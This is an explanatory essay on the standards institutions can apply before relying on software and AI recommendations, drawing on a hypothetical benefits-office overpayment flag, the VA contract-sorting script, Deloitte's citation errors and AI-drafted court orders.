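# Intake standards for model-generated recommendations in institutional decisions

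## What is an intake standard, and what does it decide?

An intake standard is the set of conditions that a recommendation from software must meet before an institution may give it any weight in a decision. Hospitals, courts, banks, regulators and public agencies all receive such recommendations. A program may assign a defendant a risk score, propose that an insurer deny a claim, or draft the findings of an inspection. Before judging whether a recommendation is persuasive, the institution uses the standard to decide whether it knows enough about the recommendation to consider it at all.

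The term "intake standard" is not settled. Judges decide a similar question about expert witnesses, which they call admissibility, and American benefits law requires "independent verification" of computer matches. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a "Validity Case," in which an institution sets out the claim it relies on, the evidence for that claim and the uses the evidence supports.

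A *recommendation* is any machine-produced output that proposes an action or a finding to an institution, whether it is a score, a label or a page of text. The *claim* is the statement about the world whose truth the recommendation depends on. The *intake check* is the step at which a person, a panel or another program applies the standard.

This definition of a recommendation is wide because an institution can reduce the scrutiny it faces by calling a tool a mere aid. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes litigants who resist giving access to their systems by classing the systems as organisational tools rather than decision makers. If that label is accepted, scrutiny covers only the final human judgment and misses whatever the tool left out of the file. Mukundan and colleagues argue, by contrast, that an advisory score needs scrutiny whenever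 it materially affects how an institution treats someone.

### A flag at the benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office pays unemployment benefit of $350 a week, but nothing for a week in which the claimant earned $300 or more. A woman claims for the first eight weeks of a quarter and receives $2,800. Some months later, the office receives an employer's return for that quarter showing that she earned $5,200 in wages. The office's software compares the two records and spreads the wages evenly over the quarter's thirteen weeks, which gives $400 a week. It then flags a probable overpayment in all eight weeks to an officer and recommends recovering the $2,800.

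The flag may be right. If she worked all quarter at $400 a week, she owes the full amount. But the employer would have filed the same return if she had started in week nine at $1,040 a week, after her claim had ended, and then she would owe nothing.

The office is fictional, but its problem is common enough that federal guidance covers it. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015) sets out what states must do before they treat a computer match as an overpayment, and the department's September 2026 planning guidance still cites it. A later set of questions and answers, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Attachment to UIPL No. 01-16, Change 1*, covers a nearly identical case. A state that has only a quarterly wage figure does not know what the person earned in any given week, so it cannot establish an overpayment from that figure alone.

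### From data to decision

Five things lie between the employer's return and the woman's bank account, and each can be in order while the next one fails.

| Step | At the benefits office | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Benefit payments and one quarterly wage return | The return belongs to somebody with a similar name |
| Output | A match, and a figure of $400 a week | The average hides when she worked |
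| Claim | The office paid her $2,800 too much | She earned under $300 in some or all of the eight weeks |
| Recommendation | Recover $2,800 | The debt is real, but she qualifies for a waiver |
| Decision | An official determination, open to appeal | The officer signs without looking |

The output and the recommendation can be the same message, but the recommendation has an action attached, and that action needs its own reason.

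Mukundan and colleagues argue that most of the problems arise in moving from one step to the next. Their main example is an employer whose model predicts which applicants will stay for a year. Managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer proposes to reject low scorers automatically. This involves three claims: a forecast about retention, a judgment of character, and a prediction that excluding low scorers will improve recruitment. A good record of predicting retention supports only the first claim, and only for people like those the employer hired in the past. Accurate data doesn't help much either, because an applicant can agree that the employer has her job history right and still dispute what the employer infers from it.

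The benefits office could make the same unsupported inference by calling the overpayment fraud. That would add a claim about what the woman intended, which wage returns don't show. The Department of Labor requires agency staff to make every fraud determination because these cases depend on credibility and intent.

Test theorists have studied the step from claim to action. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) distinguishes interpreting a model's test score from making a "decision inference", which combines the score with a practical rule for acting on it. A sound interpretation of the score does not justify the rule, which needs separate support, such as evidence that it treats relevant groups fairly.

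Intake comes after the recommendation arrives and before the officer weighs it against anything else, such as the woman's payslips or her account on the telephone. This separate step is needed because the officer can't discount a poorly supported flag by the right amount unless she knows roughly how often such flags are wrong, and for what sort of claimant. Without that knowledge, even a sensible officer has to guess, and a precise dollar figure may lead her to discount the flag too little.

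*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study based on sixteen interviews, quotes a lawyer with more than twenty years' experience who described the same predicament. Probation officers used to explain why they thought a person was likely to reoffend, and a defence attorney could question their expertise. Now the attorney gets a number instead, and the lawyer asked, "what am I supposed to do with that score?" One interview cannot show how common the problem is, but it does show that a recommendation entering a case with no intake step can leave the attorney without an explanation or an expert to question.

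### Approving a system and accepting one recommendation

Institutions often confuse approving a system for a kind of use with accepting one of its recommendations in a particular case. For example, a panel reviews test results and agrees that matching software may flag possible overpayments. That is separate from an officer agreeing that a flag about a particular woman may count against her.

Suppose the office had tried its software on 1,000 old files and found 900 of its flags correct. That might be a good reason to approve the software. But the 100 wrong flags would look the same on the screen as the others, and the officer could not tell from the test whether the flag in front of her was correct. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* argues that a validation study on a different population cannot reveal whether a person's result came from her own circumstances,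 from the group the system placed her in, or from a mismatch between the people studied and the people being assessed.

Forensic science has had terms for this since 2016, when the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists advising the White House, reviewed methods such as fingerprint and bitemark comparison. Temple Law School's *POTUS, PCAST and Forensics* recounts that the council reported separately on each method's "foundational validity" and its "validity as applied". In an addendum, PCAST (2017) added that a study establishes a method only within the range of problems it tested. Good results on DNA from a single person do not show that the method works on a mixture in which the suspect contributed 1%. By the same reasoning, an institution can approve a system only for the kinds of people and tasks in its tests, which make up its validated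 domain.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that New York's rules and policies on AI in the courts ask lawyers and judges to follow one sequence: understand the tool, verify its outputs, then review and certify before filing. Understanding the tool does not replace verifying each output. The paper criticizes the rules for not explaining how to carry out these steps.

Institutions sometimes deliberately let a general approval replace the check on each case. The Social Security Administration's *Interface Operations and Related Issues* (1997) requires staff to independently verify data from a computer match before they act against a recipient of Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with low incomes. Staff can skip this step if the data cover only identity and the amount of another federal benefit, and the agency's Data Integrity Board has found a high degree of confidence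 in their accuracy. Matches with the Department of Veterans Affairs meet this test, and when the data need no further work, the system automatically posts them, generates the notice and adjusts the payment.

This seems defensible because the claim is narrow. Another agency is reporting what it paid, so there is almost nothing left to infer. The wage flag requires more inference, from a quarter's total to a particular week. The Department of Labor holds that a wage match alone is insufficient, even when checked against a second database. The state has to check with the employer or the claimant. The department also declines to rule in advance on whether particular vendors' products comply, so the state has to approve the system too.

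### What a check can decide, and who pays for its errors

An intake check has four possible results. The officer can *reject* the flag, for example because the wage return belongs to another person, and it then carries no weight. Rejection does not settle whether the claimant owes money, and the office may still find out by ordinary inquiry. The officer can *return it for more information* and wait until the employer supplies weekly earnings. She can *accept it for a limited use*, as a reason to write to the claimant but not to take the claimant's money. Or she can *accept* it, after which she considers it with the rest of the evidence, and a payslip may still outweigh it.

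American unemployment law allows only limited use of a computer match by itself. After a match, the state must gather the facts and hear the claimant, and it may not begin recovery until it has issued an official determination.

Mukundan and colleagues set out a comparable scale for whole systems, but its top finding is stricter, permitting only bounded use with restrictions and monitoring. Under their scale, if evidence later contradicts a claim, the institution suspends its reliance and reopens past decisions. An office that checks individual flags can do the equivalent only if somebody records which flags it accepted.

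A check can go wrong in two ways. *False acceptance* lets a wrong recommendation through. In the example, the office pursues the woman for $2,800 she does not owe, and she must find the time and documents for an appeal. The office later pays for hearings and refunds. *False rejection* turns a correct recommendation away, and the benefit fund loses $2,800. No individual is likely to complain about that loss, but agencies are accountable for it. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 14-26* (2026) sets states the goal of establishing overpayments equal to at least 57.5% of the amount the department estimates they could detect and recover. An office that rejected every doubtful flag would struggle to meet that goal.

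A strict intake standard can harm the claimant. If the software recommends *approving* a benefit, wrongly rejecting that recommendation can leave an entitled person without income, while wrongly accepting it creates an overpayment that the agency may later recover from the claimant.

Returning a flag also has a cost, which someone must bear while the question stays open. For people still drawing benefits, the Department of Labor places that cost on the state, which presumes continued eligibility until it has decided otherwise. If a match raises a doubt on a Tuesday, the state must either reach a determination or pay by the Friday of the following week. But if the state has given proper notice, the claimant has not replied, and the employer's information is enough to establish the overpayment for a given week, the state may issue a non-fraud determination without further staff action. This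 saves the office a good deal of work, but it leaves a claimant who never opened the letter with no recourse except an appeal.

### Scoring models and large language models

The software in the example is a fixed procedure. It takes the same fields from every file and treats them the same way until somebody replaces it, so the office can run it on old cases and count the errors. The office can test a statistical scoring model with fixed weights the same way. The error rate on old cases will be fairly close to the rate for next month's flags if next month's claimants resemble the old ones.

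Now suppose the office gives the whole file to a large language model and asks for a draft finding. Staff can ask it any question about any document, in any wording. Mukundan and colleagues argue that an average benchmark score then guarantees little, because nobody can justify assuming that future requests will resemble the test. They want explicit limits on tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, and they treat a new model as a reason to validate again.

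The draft also includes reasons, which contain further claims. A medical summary that turns "possible drug reaction" into "drug allergy" reads as smoothly as a correct one. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of summaries that GPT-4, a 2023 model, wrote for 100 emergency-department visits. In that study, 42% of the summaries contained invented material and 47% left out something clinically relevant, though the average potential for harm was low.

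A fluent recommendation can also hide missing facts. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading AI platforms on unemployment cases written with the help of Colorado's training materials. Some cases left out facts that the law requires. The platforms had the statutes and official guidance, but they averaged 15% accuracy on the incomplete cases because they ruled the claimant eligible or ineligible when the right answer was to find out more. With more elaborate prompts, they also held back on clear cases. A procedure that made the model list missing facts before deciding reached 89% accuracy overall, though its designers ran the test themselves. The rule-based legal programs of earlier decades were brittle, but they stopped when a required fact was missing.

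The officer can question a language model, which is an advantage at intake. Several of Yu and colleagues' interviewees preferred chatbots for that reason. But the model's answer is also output, and she has to check it as she did the original recommendation.

With either kind of software, the officer who has the $2,800 flag on her screen would want to know:

1. Where did it come from: which program and version, which wage return, and did a colleague edit it on the way?
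2. What does it assume, apart from wages that fell evenly over thirteen weeks?
3. Has anyone tested the program on claimants like this one, who may have started a job mid-quarter?
4. How much evidence does recovering the money call for, compared with sending a letter?
5. What did the supplier and her own agency have to disclose before they put the program to use?
6. If the woman appeals, could a court refuse to consider the flag?
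7. Would more information on the screen help the officer to recognise a wrong flag?
8. How often do officers reject flags in practice, and what share of the wrong ones do they catch (the detection rate)?
9. What would she need, in time, authority or access to the employer, for her check to be able to reject anything?

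## Where did the recommendation come from?

The officer with the $2,800 flag on her screen can find out where it came from only if somebody kept a *provenance* record, which lists the system and its version, the inputs, the instructions, the sources and any later human edits. The record can be short, as long as each entry lets her check something she could not check from the flag alone. The table below shows an example for the fictional benefits office.

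| Item | Entry at the benefits office | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Wage-match program, release 4.2 | Whether the office tested this release or an older one |
| Date | Run on 3 March | Whether the employer corrected its return after that day |
| Inputs and omissions | Benefit payments and one quarterly return; no start date, no weekly wages | Whether the program had the fact on which the claim depends |
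| Instructions or prompt | Spread wages evenly over thirteen weeks | Which rule turned the data into a claim |
| Sources retrieved | The text of the earnings rule, as it stood that day | Whether the rule exists, applies and is still in force |
| Human edits | A colleague changed "possible" to "probable" | Which words a person chose, and on what grounds |
| Builder and payment | A vendor that earns a share of recovered money | Whether somebody gains from one kind of answer |

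The entry on omissions is the most useful one here. An officer who sees that the program had no start date knows that it could not distinguish thirteen weeks of work from five. The payment entry matters because a vendor on commission gains from every flag that leads to a recovery, whether or not the flag was right. Medicare's WISeR pilot raises the same concern because it ties vendors' pay to the spending they avert.

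In *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, Sarker (2026) proposes a fuller record with eleven parts. This record also includes the final decision, the accountable reviewer, the reason for any override and the eventual outcome. An office needs those extra entries to count how often its officers rejected flags and to check whether they were right. Sarker presents the design as conceptual and has not tried it in a working institution. He also warns that such a store can leak confidential data or become a source of bias, so an office has to control who can read the records and how long it keeps them.

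### The contracts that the model did not finish reading

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a script to sort the contracts of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans. The script used a large language model to label as "munchable" the contracts that the VA could cancel. A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and Lavingia finished the first version of the script on his second day.

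ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, established from the code that the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. Experts told the reporters that OpenAI's models could by then accept more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had a contract for.

The effect was clearest in a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, the hoists that hospital staff use to reposition patients. The model returned "not found" for every field it was supposed to extract. It still labelled the contract munchable, on the grounds that there was no evidence of direct clinical support and the work was presumably administrative, although the contract called the lifts "critical safety devices". The AI platforms that Afane and colleagues tested did the same with incomplete unemployment cases. For the lift contract, a one-line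 rule to return any contract unread if every field is empty could have prevented the error.

Other errors came from asking the model for facts that the government already had. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Public spending databases held the correct figures. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected these errors.

It is less clear how officials used the output. The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and Lavingia told ProPublica that he gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" ones at the top. He said nobody terminated a contract without human review, and a VA spokesman described multiple reviews by contracting experts and senior staff. ProPublica's reporters identified at least two dozen contracts from the list that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research.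 The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts overall but did not give Congress the details, and many employees said they could not see who made the final decisions. No public record connects a flag to a reviewer and a decision, so the overlap doesn't establish that the contracts were cancelled because the script flagged them.

The instructions were worth saving too. ProPublica found that every clarification added to the prompt in response to past errors addressed the model's flagging too few contracts. A VA employee who received only the sorted list could not tell that somebody had tuned the prompt to flag more.

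### A signed record of a wrong answer

Suppose the benefits office keeps a perfect record and locks it against tampering. The technology for this exists. Content Credentials are a form of signed metadata built on an open standard from an industry coalition, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). They work roughly as follows:

1. The program that makes or edits a file writes a manifest, a list of statements about which tool acted on the file, when, and what it did.
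2. It computes a hash of the content, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the content.
3. It signs the manifest and the hash with a private cryptographic key.
4. A reader's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature against a certificate that identifies the signer.

If all these checks succeed, the reader knows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. She knows only as much about its editing history as the signers chose to state. The procedure doesn't check whether the content is true. Even if the flag has a valid signature from the wage-match program, an accurate date and an unbroken history, the woman could owe nothing.

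Missing credentials prove little either, since many programs never write them and others strip them out when someone uploads or converts a file. Credentials help with one problem, forged or altered documents. The documents in the cases below were genuine, and everyone knew which firm had written the report and which judges had issued the orders.

### Three questions about a citation

When a recommendation relies on sources, the easiest way to check its content is to look them up. Emails released by Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that a report the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government in 2025 failed at every step of that check.

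1. **Does the source exist?** The reviewer looks for the author, title and year in a library catalogue, the journal's own contents page or a court's database. Deloitte cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed to a journalist that neither existed.
2. **Does it say this?** The reviewer opens the source and finds the quotation or number. Deloitte quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.
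3. **Does it support the claim?** The reviewer reads enough of the source to see what it argues. Deloitte cited an article by Terry Carney, under a wrong title, to justify a principle of software design. According to the journalist's enquiry, the real article argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

The first step needs no expertise, but it requires matching names. The case number Deloitte gave for the court order belongs to a real judgment in an unrelated migration case. A checker who confirmed only that the number matched a real judgment would have passed it.

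Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises a LawDistrict analysis of 3,609 errors in court documents, which gives a rough idea of what each step can catch. Invented cases made up 53% of the errors, false quotations 20%, and real cases wrongly described 26%. The analysis covers only errors that somebody noticed, and a misdescribed case is harder to spot than an invented one, so the true share of misdescribed cases, which only the third step can catch, is probably higher.

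Some courts now require part of this check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites one state's new rule that filers must verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule covers the first step and at least some of the second. It is less clear whether a filer would break it by giving an accurate citation to a real case for something the case does not hold.

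Institutions still need to check the output of specialised tools. The same library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which put the rate of invented material at 17% to 33% for legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering. Newer systems may do better, but the user still can't tell without checking whether a particular answer contains invented material.

The program that wrote the text should not check it unsupervised either. A Louisiana lawyer learned from a law clerk that his first draft contained fabricated quotations. He asked Claude, the chatbot that had helped write the brief, to correct them, and he filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge fined him $1,000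 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion.

That last detail is the best argument against rejecting a document just because it cites an invented source. A claim can be true even if its citation is false, so an institution that throws out the whole document may lose a sound recommendation. Returning the document for correction usually makes more sense, provided that somebody repeats all three steps on the corrected version.

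### Who caught the errors

Deloitte's report reviewed the Targeted Compliance Framework, which Australia uses to enforce the obligations of jobseekers on benefits. Officials looked at the footnotes before they accepted the report. On 1 July 2025, one of them sent Deloitte a list of twelve "formatting issues", nine about broken links and three about page numbers, in emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released. A broken link can be a typing error or the only visible sign that a source never existed, but the official did not ask in the list which explanation applied.

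Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, noticed the errors after the department published the report, and said he alerted the press (Fortune, 2025). The *Australian Financial Review* sent its questions on 22 August. Until then, every check had taken place inside the two organisations with an interest in finishing the project.

Deloitte gave its account on 2 September in a letter to the Department of Finance. At the end of the project, its staff had used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" the citations. They gave the tool the full list of sources and the draft citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. The instruction to complete the citations may have contributed to the errors, because a language model asked to complete a partial citation tends to supply a plausible author or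 page number whether or not the source list contains one.

The department and Deloitte also disagreed about what Deloitte had disclosed. The department had assessed a written proposal and agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte wrote that it had told the department what caused the citation errors. Tania Rishniw, the deputy secretary responsible, replied that nobody had mentioned generative AI, and she demanded the final instalment back. Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), an Australian Greens press release about a Senate hearing. A provenance record listing each tool and what it was used for would have settled the dispute and shown officials which footnotes to check first.

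Deloitte sent corrected documents on 26 September and stood by all its findings and recommendations. That may be fair for the findings that came from examining the software, but it is less convincing for the passages that relied on the literature. The department's later check of the references lists Deloitte's source for one non-existent book attributed to Crawford as a different work, by Crawford and two colleagues. Yet Deloitte described its changes to the body of the report as a corrected case summary and edits for grammar and structure. It seems the firm kept the sentence that cited the book and found a new source for it. After further corrections, the current version of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) is dated 3 February 2026.

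Deloitte's review ran and missed things. In two American courts the same summer, the review never ran at all.

On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case against CorMedix. Defence lawyers wrote to him on 22 July about errors in it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the opinion attributed false quotations to the defendants and to earlier decisions, and it reported that courts had denied motions to dismiss which they had in fact granted. Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July. In a letter to the courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of his chambers, and that staff had mistakenly released an early draft before the usual citation checks. His ban on generative AI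 had been only verbal, and he has since put it in writing.

Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary order on 20 July that paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law, and referred to four people who appear nowhere in the record. After the state's lawyers pointed this out in a motion, the judge replaced the order on 23 July. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the original, and that the draft had not gone through the review process. He called the mistakes "clerical".

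On appeal, the Fifth Circuit disagreed. In October 2026 it vacated the preliminary injunction and ordered the case transferred to another judge, because "an objective observer might question the impartiality of the proceedings", according to *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Dechert.

Wingate's new procedure is the more interesting of the two reforms. A second clerk now reviews every draft independently, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and attach it to the final draft. A clerk can't print a case that doesn't exist, so the printing requirement enforces the first step of the citation check. It also gives the judge the text needed for the other two steps. Printing uses paper and takes about an hour of a clerk's time, which is perhaps why chambers did not do it before.

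In both courts, the first people outside chambers to check the text were the opposing lawyers, whose client stood to lose. Benefit claimants seldom have anyone to check the text for them.

The same problem occurs in court filings on a much larger scale. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions in which a party relied on material invented by AI. An early entry is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a lawyer using ChatGPT cited ten fabricated cases. Vaquill AI, a legal software vendor, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and reported that it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States.

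The trend is less clear than the total. Legal Reader counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 for the whole of 2025. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the worldwide number fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true if the peak came early in the year. The database relies on contributors, so the counts for recent quarters may also rise as they submit more decisions.

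The database contains only errors that somebody, usually the judge or the other side, caught after the text had reached a court. The consequences ranged from a warning to suspension, and Legal Reader puts the recorded fines at more than $1.15 million. People without a lawyer filed 60% of the American cases. The database covers errors in legal argument, and courts apply separate rules when deciding whether to exclude machine output offered as evidence.

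### Asking the same question twice

A reviewer who doubts a recommendation may want to run the system again. This is easy with the wage-match program, because it follows a fixed procedure that gives the same answer every time.

A large language model can give a different answer to an identical question because it writes by drawing lots. At each point it assigns a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It then turns the scores into probabilities, where *s* is a token's score and *T* is a setting called temperature:

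probability of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ the sum of exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*) over all tokens *j*

Suppose a draft finding begins "The office should", and the model has only two options for the next word: "recover", with a score of 2, and "inquire", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "recover" 73% of the time and "inquire" 27% of the time. At 0.5, the split is 88% to 12%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing "recover", the higher-scoring word, approaches 100%. The model uses each chosen word when it computes the next scores, so drawing a different word can lead to a different recommendation with different reasons.

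Setting the temperature to zero, where the provider allows it, stops the model from choosing words at random, but the output can still vary. Computers round off long sums, so the result can depend on the order in which a server adds the numbers. That order can change with the server's hardware and how many other requests it is handling. When two possible next words have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen. Providers also update models without changing the product name, and a system that searches the web may find different pages next week.

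To let someone re-examine an output, then, an office has to save more than the question that the officer typed:

- the exact model version, the date, and settings such as temperature
- the full prompt, including any standing instructions from the vendor or the office
- the input text as the model received it, after any cutting
- copies of the documents it retrieved, since links change
- the raw output, before anybody edited it

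With all five, a reviewer can often repeat the run and check whether the answer stays the same. If ten runs split six to four between recovery and inquiry, the officer would know that the recommendation was close to a coin toss. Ten identical answers would be much less informative, because a model that never received the start date can make the same mistake every time.

Repeating the run is often unnecessary. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) describes how ProPublica's reporters worked from a memory card with the VA script's source code and some of its early results. They compared the saved results with the contracts and called people who knew what the contractors did. The two judges, by contrast, took their flawed rulings off the public docket, and neither mentioned keeping the prompts or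 the chatbot's answers. Court clerks retain copies of the rulings, and Wingate's original is still public as an exhibit to a later motion.

Models also become unavailable when vendors retire them. *AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) therefore proposes a stricter test, under which people must be able to use, audit and justify finished AI-assisted work without access to the model that helped make it. The benefits office could meet that test with the wage return, the text of the earnings rule and a page of arithmetic. It would also have to state on that page that it had assumed even earnings across the quarter.

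## What does the recommendation assume?

Anyone who reads the wage-match program's instructions can see that it assumes wages were spread evenly over thirteen weeks. Other assumptions don't appear in any instructions because people made them earlier, when they chose the records, decided what to predict or set the score that triggers a flag. The table below sorts these assumptions into four groups, with examples from the benefits office and the employer whose model predicts which applicants will stay for a year.

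| The assumption concerns | At the benefits office | At the employer |
|---|---|---|
| What the data measure | A quarterly return shows what she earned in a given week | Staff files show who left and why |
| What the label stands for | "Overpaid" means she earned $300 or more in a week she claimed | "Likely to stay" means "diligent" |
| What the data leave out | Her start date doesn't matter | Working conditions and rival job offers don't matter |
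| How bad each error is | A wrongful recovery is no worse than a missed overpayment | Turning away a good applicant costs little |

### Does the label fit what the program measured?

Mukundan and colleagues test such assumptions with three terms, which they adapt from measurement theory and research methods:

- *Construct validity*: the output measures the thing its label names.
- *Internal validity*: the evidence supports the relationship that the institution asserts, in the setting where somebody studied it. Researchers usually reserve this term for claims about causes, but the paper uses it more broadly.
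- *External validity*: that support carries over to the people and the setting where the institution will use the system.

The employer's model falls short on all three. People leave jobs because of bad conditions or better offers, so "diligent" is the wrong label, and even "retention" needs a definition that separates resignations from dismissals. A degree from a prestigious university may predict good staff ratings because earlier advantages helped the person get both the degree and the best assignments. External validity is limited because the employer has outcomes only for people it hired.

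A model's output can measure what it is meant to measure, a property called construct validity. Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, has a clinical definition and signs visible in photographs of the retina, so a program that detects it from them has a clear target. Health spending is a much worse measure of health need, because people with poor access to care spend less than their illness warrants.

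More data will not always settle what a label means. Let *o* stand for everything in the records and *z* for the hidden fact that the institution wants to know. Any model of the two has the form

p(*o*, *z*) = p(*o*) × q(*z* | *o*)

The records can determine p(*o*), but not *q*, the link from records to hidden fact. In the benefits case, *o* is a quarterly total of $5,200 and *z* is the pattern of weekly wages. A million more quarterly totals would describe p(*o*) very precisely but would not narrow down *z*. Only a different kind of evidence, such as a payslip, can do that.

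Mukundan and colleagues suggest handling the remaining uncertainty by asking whether the same action would be justified under every credible possibility. Sending the claimant a letter would meet that test, but taking $2,800 from her would not.

### What an omission does to a score

The paper uses a standard formula to show how a missing variable distorts a model. Suppose a student's university performance *Y* depends on her test score *X*₁ and the quality of her school *X*₂:

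*Y* = α + β₁*X*₁ + β₂*X*₂ + ε

Here ε is an error that averages zero whatever the values of *X*₁ and *X*₂. If the university leaves out school quality and fits a line on test scores alone, the slope *b*₁ differs from β₁ by

*b*₁ − β₁ = β₂ × Cov(*X*₁, *X*₂) / Var(*X*₁)

If β₁ = 0.5, β₂ = 0.4, the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, the fitted slope is 0.7, of which 0.2 comes from schooling. The model may still predict grades well, since good schools and high scores tend to go together. But if the university takes a student's low score to mean she has a limited capacity to learn, it partly penalizes her for her school, and rejecting her would add to the original disadvantage.

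Nobody can calculate the bias from the data at hand, because the variable is missing. Based on the formula, a reviewer can ask someone who knows the field whether the missing factor affects the outcome and whether it varies with something the model uses. If either answer is no, omitting the factor does not bias the slope. Adding every available variable is not a solution. Including a variable that is an effect of two others can create a false association between them, and collecting more personal data needs its own justification.

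### The Validity Case, and who would judge it

A Validity Case puts these assumptions on paper for each claim that an institution relies on. Mukundan and colleagues give it seven questions. For the wage flag, the answers could be short:

1. **What claim supports the decision?** The woman earned $300 or more in each of the eight weeks.
2. **Do the records support that meaning?** They show a quarterly total and nothing about weeks.
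3. **What could undermine the inference?** A job that began mid-quarter, a bonus, or another person with her name.
4. **Why does the evidence apply here?** The office would have to show that it tested the program on people with irregular work.
5. **What reliance is justified?** A letter to her or to the employer.
6. **Who must answer a challenge?** A named official who can examine the evidence, disregard the flag and correct the decision.
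7. **When must reliance change?** After a new release, a new reporting rule or a run of successful appeals. The case also names who can suspend use.

An assessor then decides what the institution must do. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reword or withdraw it. If the meaning is clear but the evidence is insufficient, the institution must find more evidence, or narrow or postpone its use of the claim. It may not treat its own uncertainty as proof against the person. In the hiring example, the employer would have to remove the word "diligence" everywhere, including from the reason codes and the guidance to managers. It would also have to postpone automatic rejection until it had evidence on actual applicants and on whether the policy improves recruitment.

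The proposal is less definite about who judges the evidence. Suppliers would document what a system can do, the institution would justify its own use, and a "designated assessor" would decide whether the evidence fits the claim. The paper recommends an independent assessor where the consequences are severe, the assumptions are in dispute or the institution has a reason to want a particular answer, which describes most benefit recovery. It does not estimate the cost, and it acknowledges that the method needs empirical evaluation, including a test of whether assessors would reach consistent findings.

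Whether an institution could comply would probably depend on cost. Suppose an outside expert charges $20,000 to assess one claim. An agency that handles 10,000 flags a year pays $2 a flag, and a small office with 100 flags pays $200. The employer has three claims to defend and would have to pay again for each new version of a language model. Shared evidence from suppliers would cut some of this expense, but not the cost of assessing local use.

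Asking this only of software is also unfair. Job interviews and an officer's hunches rest on assumptions too, and few institutions have validated them. Mukundan and colleagues accept that human alternatives need equivalent scrutiny. Without it, a strict standard could push institutions back to untested methods. Still, the seven short answers above required no outside expert, and the second is enough to stop the office from recovering money on the flag alone.

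### The costs inside a cut-off

Many programs produce a score and recommend action when it passes a *cut-off*. The right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of error is, which the program cannot learn from wage records.

Let *p* be the probability that the claimant owes the money. Let C_FP be the cost of wrongful action, here recovering money from someone who owes nothing, and C_FN the cost of wrongful inaction, here missing a real overpayment. Measure both against the cost of deciding correctly. Then

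- recovering the money has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP
- leaving it has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN

Recovery is the better choice when (1 − *p*) × C_FP is less than *p* × C_FN. Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN), so the office should act when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrongful recovery is four times as bad as a missed overpayment, the cut-off is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5. A flag with a probability of 0.7 would therefore lead to recovery in an office that uses the second cut-off but not in one that uses the first, even though both have the same evidence and the same program.

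A supplier that ships its product with a default cut-off of 0.5 has made a policy choice, perhaps without noticing. An agency can work out what that choice is, because a cut-off of *t* implies that a wrongful action is *t* / (1 − *t*) times as bad as a wrongful inaction. The ratio is nine to one at a cut-off of 0.9 and one to four at 0.2. Officials should not accept a default if they would not defend its ratio in public.

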